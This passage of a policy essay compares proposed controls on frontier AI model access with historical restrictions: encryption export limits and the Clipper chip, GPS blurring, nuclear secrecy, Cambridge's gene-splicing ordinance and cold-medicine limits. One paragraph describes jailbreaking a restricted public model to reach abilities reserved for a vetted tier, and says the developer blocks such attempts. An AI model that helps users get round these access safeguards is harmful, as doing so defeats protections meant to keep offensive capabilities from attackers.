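The two forces could combine, because a company has the money, the staff, and the means of reaching every customer at once that an unorganized public lacks. In July 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York City wanted to cap Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait. The city dropped the cap within days, though it imposed one three years later. In March 2024, TikTok sent its American users an alert urging them to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner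 to sell the app. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that same day. Congress soon passed it, but Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him among young voters, put off enforcing the law through 2025.

A chatbot developer could quickly copy this tactic by telling users that Washington was withholding the model they had paid for and giving them a button for writing to Congress. But Uber and TikTok were defending services their users already had. A message about a withheld model would first have to make people want it, so the tactic would work best against a shutdown like June's.

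Companies haven't needed to rally the public so far. Nvidia and Sacks argued about China and innovation, and they only had to persuade Trump, who was inclined to agree. Meta or xAI would be more likely to lead a public revolt than OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have trouble opposing a review they had endorsed. Companies will be more tempted to try one as lobbying the White House stops being enough. From January 2027 they will face a Democratic Congress that Trump does not control, and whose members may care more about letters from constituents.

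## Restrictions that were dropped: encryption and satellite positioning

In the 1990s, technology companies and an angry public campaigned together against the US government's security restrictions on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. By January 2000 the government had dropped most of those restrictions. That May it also stopped deliberately making satellite navigation less accurate for civilians, although no comparable campaign had demanded it.

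### Export limits by key length

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes, but it would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key.

Until 1996 the US government treated encryption software as a munition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015), a history from a think tank that favors strong encryption, reports that officials usually refused licenses to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, except for some used in banking. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications, which was easy when foreigners relied on 40-bit American software.

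Officially, the limit affected only people abroad, but many companies couldn't afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one at home too. Americans got worse software because of a rule aimed at others, just as they lost Fable 5 because of the June directive. Few Americans could have noticed in the 1990s, since weak encryption looks the same as strong encryption to the user.

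Some programmers did notice. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. In 1996 prosecutors announced that they would bring no charges and gave no reason, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the State Department in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they required people to get permission before speaking. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. Patel struck those down too, but the government got her ruling put on hold while it appealed.

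### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House offered the public strong encryption on the condition that the government could unlock it. Manufacturers would build a microchip called Clipper into telephones, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department would each hold half of each copy, so that neither could listen in alone.

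At the start of each call, the chip would send an extra block of data containing its serial number and the call's temporary key, which would be encrypted with the chip's own key. Police who had recorded the call would read the serial number and take their legal authorization to both agencies to get the two halves of the chip's key. They could then rebuild that key, decrypt the temporary one and hear the conversation.

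Buying a phone with the Clipper encryption chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of these phones to make the chip a market standard. Critics suspected that a ban on other encryption would follow. NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard, and two of the 320 it received were positive. Officials adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

By June, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, had shown how to get around the wiretap feature. The receiving phone checked the extra block of data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try fake blocks until one passed. The caller would keep the strong encryption, but the police would get nothing useful. By January 1995 an industry analyst was calling Clipper dead.

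### What the 80 percent opposed

Clipper's opponents often cited a Time/CNN poll from March 1994, and so do historians. Kehl and colleagues write that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. But TIME reported only that 80 percent opposed it "when informed" about it, in a passage that McCandlish (1994) circulated to fellow activists in *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper*. The pollsters had evidently described the chip to the 1,000 people they questioned, so the answers depended partly on that description. The poll also found that two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, a more reliable result because the question required no knowledge of Clipper.

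The most committed opponents signed an internet petition. *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, a press release from April 1994, reported more than 47,000 signatures and called the petition the largest electronic one up to then. The total eventually passed 50,000, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). That was impressive when few households were online, though it was about one American in 5,000.

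These people feared that the government would listen to their calls, and weren't complaining that somebody else had a better phone. Their anger fits Brehm's theory of reactance, since they saw a threat to a freedom they already had, and it is a poor precedent for resentment about exclusion. The export limit was the rule that left Americans with worse products, but the poll's question on Clipper did not cover it.

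Public hostility probably helped to defeat the chip, because people could decline to buy it, but the policy behind it continued. Officials promoted software versions of the same idea for three more years, and in 1996 they proposed that private companies hold the keys, under the new name of key recovery. The export limits also remained for nearly six years after the poll.

| Date | What companies could export |
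|---|---|
| Before October 1996 | Mostly products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| October 1996 | 56-bit keys for two years, if the company promised to build key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys with no license and no promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, for most buyers outside sanctioned countries |

### Who ended the encryption controls

Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people who took part in the dispute why the White House abandoned key escrow in late 1997. Most credited industry more than any other factor. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security had argued that foreigners would never buy products whose keys the U.S. government could obtain. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor." Several interviewees thought PGP had hardly mattered, because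 it was too difficult for ordinary people to use.

Richard George of the NSA disagreed. He thought the court rulings were the main cause and that the administration had realized a country "up in arms" about privacy would never accept the policy.

The memories of eleven people more than twenty years later are weak evidence, especially since 55 were invited and lobbyists tend to credit lobbying. But McConnell and William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, also stressed industry's resistance, and they had less reason to overstate its importance.

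Claims about industry's losses were hard to verify. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range so wide that it was little better than a guess. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper came out, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that escrowed products wouldn't sell abroad. He thought companies might have found a way to sell them, for example by leaving the keys to Turkish phones in Turkey, but the NSA was in no position to win an argument about markets.

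The evidence for foreign substitutes was better. A software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold such products, and that their average quality was about the same as that of American products. By then the limits could hardly stop a determined foreign buyer from getting strong encryption, and they mainly affected which company made the sale.

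Jarvis and Martin conclude that the court rulings had little influence on key escrow, based partly on the fact that McConnell could not recall the cases coming up in policy briefings. But their study ends in 1997. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld Patel's ruling for Bernstein, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Four months after the appeals ruling, the White House announced that it would drop most of the controls. The new rules exempted publicly available source code, which was what Bernstein had sued over, so the case probably shaped at least that exemption.

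Officials pursued key escrow for another three years despite the flaw Blaze found. A broader critique in 1997, by Blaze and other prominent cryptographers, probably did more damage to the policy. They found that any key recovery system would make encryption less secure and more expensive, which undercut the government's claim to know what it was doing.

Public protest mattered mainly because it gave industry an ally. Baker doubted that privacy groups could have won alone, and recalled that Microsoft and other companies had supported them for business reasons. "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins," he told Jarvis and Martin. By the late 1990s, 258 of the 435 House members were sponsoring a bill to relax the export rules, and supporters in Congress also increasingly presented such bills as good for both commerce and privacy.

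Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital rights group, recalled that some of industry's strongest supporters in Congress represented rural areas and hoped the technology would bring their constituents information that distance had kept from them. This comes close to a grievance about exclusion, but the hope was about the internet in general, and the politicians seem to have held it without any revolt among their constituents.

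### Blurred signals from space

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second puts the measured distance off by about 30 meters. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military added such errors to the civilian signal to keep enemies from using it to guide weapons. Military receivers could remove the errors. Civilians could rely on their position only to within about 100 meters, which was accurate enough to find a harbor but not to steer through its channel.

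During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the blurring affected the military's own soldiers. Many carried civilian receivers because there were too few military ones, so commanders switched the blurring off.

Civilians who needed better accuracy worked around the policy with a method called differential GPS. An operator puts a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot and compares its GPS position with its true position to find the error. Nearby receivers have nearly the same error, so the operator broadcasts a correction that they can apply.

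The Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for ships and was extending it across the country for trains and road traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration was building its own system for aircraft, and companies sold corrections to other users. The Coast Guard's system was accurate to within one to three meters, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website. Without corrections, civilian receivers were accurate only to within 10 to 20 meters even after the blurring ended. The Defense Department was degrading a signal that other agencies were spending public money to correct. An enemy could also have built a correction station.

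In 1996 Clinton committed the government to stop blurring GPS signals by 2006, with yearly reviews beginning in 2000. He ended the blurring after the first review. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the secretary of defense had recommended the change in coordination with other departments. Intelligence assessments had found that it would do little harm to security, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region without affecting users elsewhere. Clinton also cited transport safety, science and business as reasons. In a fact sheet published the same day, *President Clinton* (2000), the White House reported more than 4 million users and projected that the $8 billion market would double within three years.

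Some critics accused Clinton of "giving away US security," according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). StrategyPage saw little harm, because it expected the military to switch the blurring back on over war zones. That was impossible, since the blurring could only be applied to the whole world at once. The government left it off even after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and decided in 2007 to buy new satellites that lacked the feature.

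Officials did not cite public anger in their explanations, though they would have had little reason to. The public also had little cause for anger. Boat owners had never had the accurate signal, so the policy took nothing from them, and the people who did have it were soldiers rather than rival boat owners. Anyone whose work depended on precision could get a correction for the public signal.

### Whether AI controls would fail the same way

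Both controls weakened in similar stages. Paying customers wanted what the government was withholding, and others supplied something close to it: foreign software companies for encryption and the Coast Guard for satellite positioning. The restrictions then did little to stop a capable enemy but still burdened ordinary users and American businesses, who complained to the White House. The Defense Department eventually accepted regional denial as a replacement, and the FBI lost the argument over encryption.

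AI developers are better placed to prevent substitutes. Zimmermann could write PGP on his own from published mathematics, but nobody can train a model like Mythos that way. The closest equivalent to a GPS correction is a jailbreak, which gives a Fable 5 user some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5. Anthropic can watch for jailbreaks and block them, as it did in June, whereas the Pentagon couldn't stop people from calculating GPS corrections. Open-weight models are a more serious substitute. They trail the frontier by some months, so they are more likely to undermine a control that lasts for years than one that lasts for weeks.

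AI developers also lose fewer sales to access restrictions than software companies lost to encryption limits. In 1995 Microsoft had little hope of getting a license to sell strong encryption to an ordinary German retailer, but Anthropic can sell Mythos 5 to vetted customers and Fable 5 to everyone else. The vetted tiers should therefore come under less commercial pressure than the encryption limits did. Restrictions by nationality most closely resemble the encryption limits, because they drive foreign customers to foreign competitors.

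Security agencies also have a stronger case for restrictions now than they had with encryption. Strong encryption mostly protects people, and the export limits left users less safe long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using leftover export-grade keys from the 1990s, which a computer could break within hours. Dropping the limits helped both defenders and companies. Opening Mythos to everyone would also help attackers, and some of the companies that would profit from opening it agree that they should hold it back.

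### Kept secret in December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The government mentioned the discoveries on December 2, in two notices that were hard to reconcile. As The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in the other.

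The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The companies announced no pause in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to finish switching their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years early.

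The NSA has changed its position on encryption since the 1990s, at least in public. It once wanted ordinary people to use encryption that the government could read, and it now wants the most sensitive systems to adopt stronger encryption immediately. But it still prefers to work in secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime." This report contradicts the White House's claim that companies alone decide on releases, though VandeHei didn't name the models. VandeHei still praised the handling of the encryption discoveries as smart and proactive.

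Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because their operators need time to prepare. But she thinks people can trust encryption only after experts have spent years trying to break it, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate researchers would therefore not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest that her article discloses.)

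This is the foreign-substitutes argument again, and the events support it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably do the same. But the argument doesn't fully address the NSA's concerns. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials also feared China would steal the work, and a pause leaves less to steal even if it can't prevent independent discovery. The better reply is that defenders need to know how bad the weaknesses are, and stopping the research would keep them from finding out.

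The companies cited Goldwasser in their statement, but they have so far offered neither the open inquiry nor the outside review that she values for these findings. Anthropic was more open on November 30, when it published an attack on some newer encryption. That attack would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist, so publishing it endangered nobody. Withholding the details of a flaw that may threaten current systems is consistent with publishing that attack, provided the companies release the details once it is safe.

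The Rupture Brief, a little-known news site, has already objected to the secrecy, saying that knowledge of where encryption fails was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. The companies didn't say which algorithms are weak, so someone with savings in bitcoin cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the type of mathematics bitcoin uses to prove that an owner authorized a payment. A person inside either company might know, and could trade on that knowledge.

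Bitcoin owners have a clear financial interest, know who has the information and are used to organizing online, so they are more likely to become resentful than most people without access to Mythos. Their complaint should fade as the world changes its encryption and the weaknesses matter less. But the companies gave no date for publishing the information, and a rural hospital with old equipment could take years longer to switch than Anthropic will.

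## Restrictions that were kept or renegotiated: nuclear technology, gene splicing and cold medicine

In 1946 Congress imposed much tighter secrecy on nuclear technology than officials ever applied to encryption, and part of that law is still in force. Cambridge, Massachusetts, still enforces the rules on gene splicing that it adopted in 1977, after crowds of residents filled City Hall. Americans still have to show identification to buy some cold medicines, because criminals can turn them into methamphetamine. In each case, officials dropped a strict rule and kept a milder one.

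### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of nuclear technology from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. An early version of the bill had favored releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality," according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress kept the rigid secrecy controls of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. The act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about making weapons and about producing or using nuclear fuel. People later called such information "born secret" because it was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if no official had looked at it. The act also barred private companies from owning nuclear fuel or running their own reactors.

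Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the bomb, and the act shut them out. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, had tested one in 1949. By 1953 the secrecy had offended America's closest allies and had delayed its main rival by a few years at most.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* promised that the United States would share information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries once there were enforceable safeguards against destructive uses. Keeping that promise took eight years and a new law, while Anthropic kept its similar promise about models like Mythos in less than three months.

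### Atoms for Peace

In a speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach. He said that if one nation has hope, "that hope should be shared by all" (*Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech*, 1953). Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would share it for use in farming, medicine and electricity (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Age Timeline*, 1993). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector and adviser and never held much of the world's nuclear material.

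Congress rewrote the law in 1954 so that private companies could build and run reactors under a federal license. US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) made general welfare and free enterprise official aims, but always subject to the "paramount objective" of national defense. The act also kept the Restricted Data category, which is still in the law. In 1979 the government used it to get a court order against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

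Congress gave the electricity industry and its equipment makers what they wanted by opening up civilian nuclear technology, which left few people with any reason to fight for the release of weapons designs. Software companies in the 1990s had no such compromise available because the government was trying to withhold the same strong encryption they wanted to sell.

### The treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended this exchange to most of the world. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament. The treaty recognizes only five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the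 United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

The excluded countries have complained about this ever since. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from an Indian defense research institute, traces disputes over disarmament, inspections and the transfer of technology to the first review conference in 1975. IPS (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said at the 2026 conference that it was "simply wrong" for nuclear powers to assume that others would keep their promises while neglecting their own. An opinion article in InDepthNews (2026) quoted the United States' closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ..."

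That conference ended on May 22, the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime," according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judged that countries still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

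Even so, the treaty has lasted 56 years with an inequality written into its text. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and all three have the bomb. Nuclear powers blocked agreement at the two previous conferences, the United States in 2015 and Russia in 2022, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. The excluded countries' most forceful response came in 2017, when 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Their resentment led them to demand a stricter rule rather than bombs of their own, much like the unhappy Americans who told Annenberg's pollsters that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

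Most governments would rather that neither they nor their neighbors had nuclear weapons, which explains the treaty's survival better than access to peaceful nuclear technology does. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive and hard to build in secret. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants. Many more get help using nuclear technology in cancer treatment or farming, which is useful but gives them little reason to give up nuclear weapons.

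The benefits probably add a little support for the treaty, because a country can lose them. At the 1995 conference, the parties agreed that suppliers should sell nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept full inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nuclear trade therefore gives these countries some reason to defend the treaty, just as monthly checks give retirees a reason to defend Social Security. Suppliers weakened the principle in 2008, when they agreed to trade with India even though it had never joined the treaty.

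India's 1974 nuclear test also showed the danger of sharing nuclear technology. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Cambridge and the gene splicers

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins DNA from different organisms, often by putting a new gene into a bacterium. In the mid-1970s some biologists worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. When a local weekly newspaper reported that Harvard planned a special facility for the work, people in Cambridge asked why they should live next to it.

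Their position resembled that of host communities today. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would get the discoveries, and patients around the world might get new medicines, but the neighbors would be the first people exposed to an escaped microbe. One slogan in the dispute was "No recombination without representation" (Cambridge Day, 2026).

The City Council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that high school students opened it by singing "This Land Is Your Land." Professors from Harvard and MIT testified. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of left-wing scientists, reports that the pause covered only experiments that federal guidelines placed in the two highest levels of physical containment, P3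 and P4, so laboratories could continue less risky work. The council also created a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and later extended the pause by three months.

Many people advised the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens to the board. Sullivan (1976) told the council that he had rejected this plan because it would divide the board into hostile camps. He appointed mostly lay residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor. Members visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides and once held a forum modeled on a trial.

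In December the board recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal government required, and its proposals became the basis of the city's ordinance. The Cambridge City Council's text required each institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train everyone who worked in its laboratories. The city banned work at the highest containment level, P4. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the council passed the ordinance unanimously in February 1977, and that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted to ban gene splicing altogether, voted for it.

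Researchers lost more than half a year. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the dispute, according to Gizmodo.

### Why the Cambridge rules lasted

The first big commercial benefit came in 1982, five years after the 1977 vote, when the biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge. Vellucci attended the ribbon-cutting and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes." *From Controversy to Cure* credits the city's clear rules with attracting Biogen, although the company's co-founder Phillip Sharp worked at MIT, so it might have come anyway. Tax revenue from biotechnology came too late to explain why the council agreed, but it probably helps explain why nobody has tried very hard to reopen the question.

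Residents still cared who profited. When the council extended the rules in 1981, Councilor Sandra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The city already had an ordinance, and she wanted tough enforcement.

The council also allowed for the 1977 rules to be updated. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) gives the health commissioner sixty days to act when federal guidelines change. If the commissioner does nothing, the change takes effect in the city, much as a model would go on sale by default under De Mooy's proposal. A standing biosafety committee oversees the recombinant DNA work.

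It is hard to say how much credit the hearings deserve. No epidemic came out of a gene-splicing laboratory, and the federal government began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, so fear would have faded anyway. But the hearings and the board mattered in the first seven months, when the council was one vote away from having no pause and the mayor wanted a permanent ban. Both sides accepted the board's answer, including people who had wanted a different one.

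### Behind the pharmacy counter

Pseudoephedrine, which clears a blocked nose, differs from methamphetamine by one oxygen atom. People running small illegal laboratories used to buy it in pharmacies to make methamphetamine. The laboratories caused fires and explosions, left toxic waste in houses, and injured children who lived there. According to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, police recorded more than 24,000 incidents involving laboratories, dump sites or seized equipment in 2004.

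Oklahoma was the first state to put cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, in 2004, and more than 30 others had restricted sales by late 2005. Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006. It limits each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, and requires buyers to show identification and sign a logbook.

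These limits hardly affect people with colds. Capital News Service's *Have a Cold?* (2007) reported that the daily limit is 146 tablets of the ordinary 30-milligram size. (The 30 milligrams include a salt that the law doesn't count.) The monthly limit works out to about 366 tablets, enough for an adult to take the maximum dose of eight a day for 45 days. Pharmacists told Capital News Service that the rules were not a burden on them or their customers.

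Oregon went further. From July 2006, customers there needed a prescription. Mississippi adopted the same rule in 2010.

### What happened to the laboratories

Incidents across the country fell to about 7,000 in 2007. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, compared states that restricted sales at different times and estimated that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent. They found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine, most of which came from large producers in Mexico.

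By 2010 there were more than 15,000 incidents again. Some producers had learned a method that worked with smaller amounts of pseudoephedrine, and others paid groups of people to buy the legal maximum at one store after another, which police call smurfing. Electronic systems can block a customer who has reached the limit, but GAO found they had not reduced the number of laboratories, because each buyer in a smurfing group stays within the limit.

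Researchers disagree about whether Oregon's prescription rule worked. After adjusting for differences between states, GAO associated it with a drop of more than 90 percent in the rate of laboratory incidents. *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products*, a study of monthly laboratory seizures, found no significant effect, because seizures in Oregon and nearby states had mostly reached their low months before the rule began. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that incidents also fell by 90 percent in Washington state, which required no prescription. The monthly study seems more convincing, since the rule can't have caused a decline that came before it.

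Mississippi's rule has better evidence behind it. The same study found that laboratory seizures there fell by about half when the rule began and did not fall comparably in nearby states. GAO reported large declines in most neighboring states between 2009 and 2011, but federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which gave police less reason to report them.

Bovett (2021), a lawyer for Oregon's counties, made the best case for keeping the state's rule in *Testimony of Rob Bovett before the House Health Care Committee*. He argued that people make methamphetamine locally when the imported drug is weak, scarce or expensive. When the imported drug was of poor quality between 2008 and 2012, laboratories multiplied in Kentucky, which tracked sales of cold medicine electronically, and nearly vanished in Oregon. But Kentucky is a poor comparison, because laboratories stayed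 rare throughout the West, including in states where anyone with identification could buy the medicine.

### Why Oregon gave up its prescription rule

Representative Bill Post, who sponsored the repeal of Oregon's prescription rule for pseudoephedrine, argued that Oregonians no longer needed the rule. "It worked," he said. "Meth labs went way down to almost nothing" (The Bend Bulletin's *Prescription would no longer be needed for pseudoephedrine* (2021)). The federal Oregon-Idaho HIDTA program's *2024 Threat Assessment* (2023) also attributes the repeal to the disappearance of the laboratories. A successful control can remove the evidence of the danger, and after fifteen years few voters remember why the control exists.

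The inconvenience, by contrast, was easy to see. An allergy sufferer told the Oregon Legislature that getting a prescription meant missing work or arranging childcare and then paying a fee, and that in some years they had used a weaker medicine and stayed indoors. The free-market Cascade Policy Institute cited a 2014 study that found the prescription requirement had raised prices by 35 percent.

Oregonians could also compare themselves with their neighbors in Washington, where they could drive to buy the medicine at a counter. GAO counted more than 30,000 out-of-state purchases with Oregon identification in less than a year. Jefferson Public Radio (2021) reported that Mississippi had passed its own repeal by April 2021, which left Oregon as the only state with the rule. The people who resented the rule knew what they lacked, had bought it freely before, and could see other Americans buying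 it, which fits Crosby's conditions for resentment unusually well.

Companies also wanted the repeal. CHPA (2021), the trade association for makers of nonprescription medicines, called it a "major victory for consumers." In Mississippi, sales of products with pseudoephedrine had fallen by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2011. GAO could not tell how much of that drop came from people making methamphetamine buying less and how much from people with colds buying less.

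Earlier attempts had failed, but in 2021 the House voted for repeal by 54 to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 2. Since January 2022, adults in Oregon have needed only identification to buy the medicine. Pharmacies keep it behind the counter and check each sale against an electronic system, as Droppers (2021) explains in *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*. Bovett had proposed a compromise that would let pharmacists prescribe the drug, and had warned that sales tracking would give the police too much access to customers' records. The final bill requires police to get a subpoena for a pharmacy's log.

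So far the repeal seems to have done no harm. Police in Oregon and Idaho reported no methamphetamine production laboratories in the year before the 2023 assessment. Oregon-Idaho HIDTA's *Oregon State Trend Report* (2024) describes 15 illegal laboratories that police seized in 2023, none listed as making methamphetamine. Mexican producers had switched to chemicals other than pseudoephedrine. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) reports that over 98 percent of seized samples came from this newer process.

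The same change raises doubts about the national limits. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, concluded that controls on pseudoephedrine were probably worthwhile at first. Illegal producers then adapted, but people with colds could not avoid the rules. Many now buy phenylephrine, the substitute sold on the open shelf. In 2023, a panel of government advisers unanimously found that it does not work when swallowed.

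If the national rule does little to stop methamphetamine today, it has lasted mainly because hardly anyone minds it. Makers of the medicine also support it by paying for the electronic tracking system that most states use. They had good reason to make the milder rule look sufficient, because legislators in 18 states introduced at least 69 bills to require prescriptions between 2010 and early 2013.

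### Danger, burden, benefits and voice

| | Nuclear technology | Gene splicing in Cambridge | Cold medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger | Obvious since Hiroshima | Feared, but nobody had been hurt | Burned houses and injured children, until the laboratories disappeared |
| Burden on ordinary people | Almost none | None for residents; a long delay for some researchers | Identification nationally; a prescription in Oregon until 2022 |
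| Share in the benefits | Trade and technical help for countries that accept inspections | Little in 1977; jobs and taxes later | Safer neighborhoods |
| Voice in the decision | Governments could negotiate, but five kept their weapons | Hearings, a citizens' board and a council vote | Ordinary lawmaking, with public testimony |

The evidence is clearest that a restriction's burden affects whether it keeps support. Oregon's prescription rule for cold medicine and the lighter national rule addressed the same danger in the same pharmacies, but Oregon's lasted fifteen years and the national rule is still in force. Evidence that a rule works seems to have mattered less, since Mississippi repealed its rule before Oregon did, even though there was better evidence that Mississippi's worked.

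The Cambridge case suggests that having a say in the decision can make up for a small share of the benefits, at least long enough for the benefits to arrive. The NPT suggests that a restriction can last even when the say and the benefits are divided unfairly, if people are frightened enough of what it prevents. These are reasonable guesses, because three restrictions that lasted can't show how often similar ones failed.

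Controls on AI models do well on burden, because most people never run into them, but badly on the other three. Few people notice the break-ins they prevent or the software fixes they make possible. The White House has also kept its framework secret, whereas Cambridge debated its gene-splicing rules in front of a packed hall.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Nuclear restraint relies on physical facts that have no equivalent in AI. Most power plants use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a bomb needs around 90 percent, so a supplier can share fuel without sharing a weapon. Enrichment plants are also large enough for inspectors to find and monitor. Fable 5 is Anthropic's attempt at a similarly safe version of its technology, but jailbreaking it takes much less effort than building an enrichment plant. A thief could also steal a model's parameters as a file. Governments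 could demand something in return for giving up the bomb, while a small software company that can't get Mythos has nobody to negotiate for it.

The Cambridge case fits data centers better than it fits models. Residents there wanted to restrict a laboratory, and they lost nothing by it because they had no wish to splice genes themselves. They feared a danger inside a building that the city could inspect, whereas a hacker can use a powerful model to attack a hospital a thousand miles from the computers running the model. A town that copied Cambridge's hearings could set conditions on a data center's noise, water and power, but it would have no say over who uses the model inside. It might not even keep control of the building, as Missoula has learned from the lawsuit over its zoning code. Cambridge was also dealing with two universities that were unlikely to leave, while a data center developer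 can often go to the next county.

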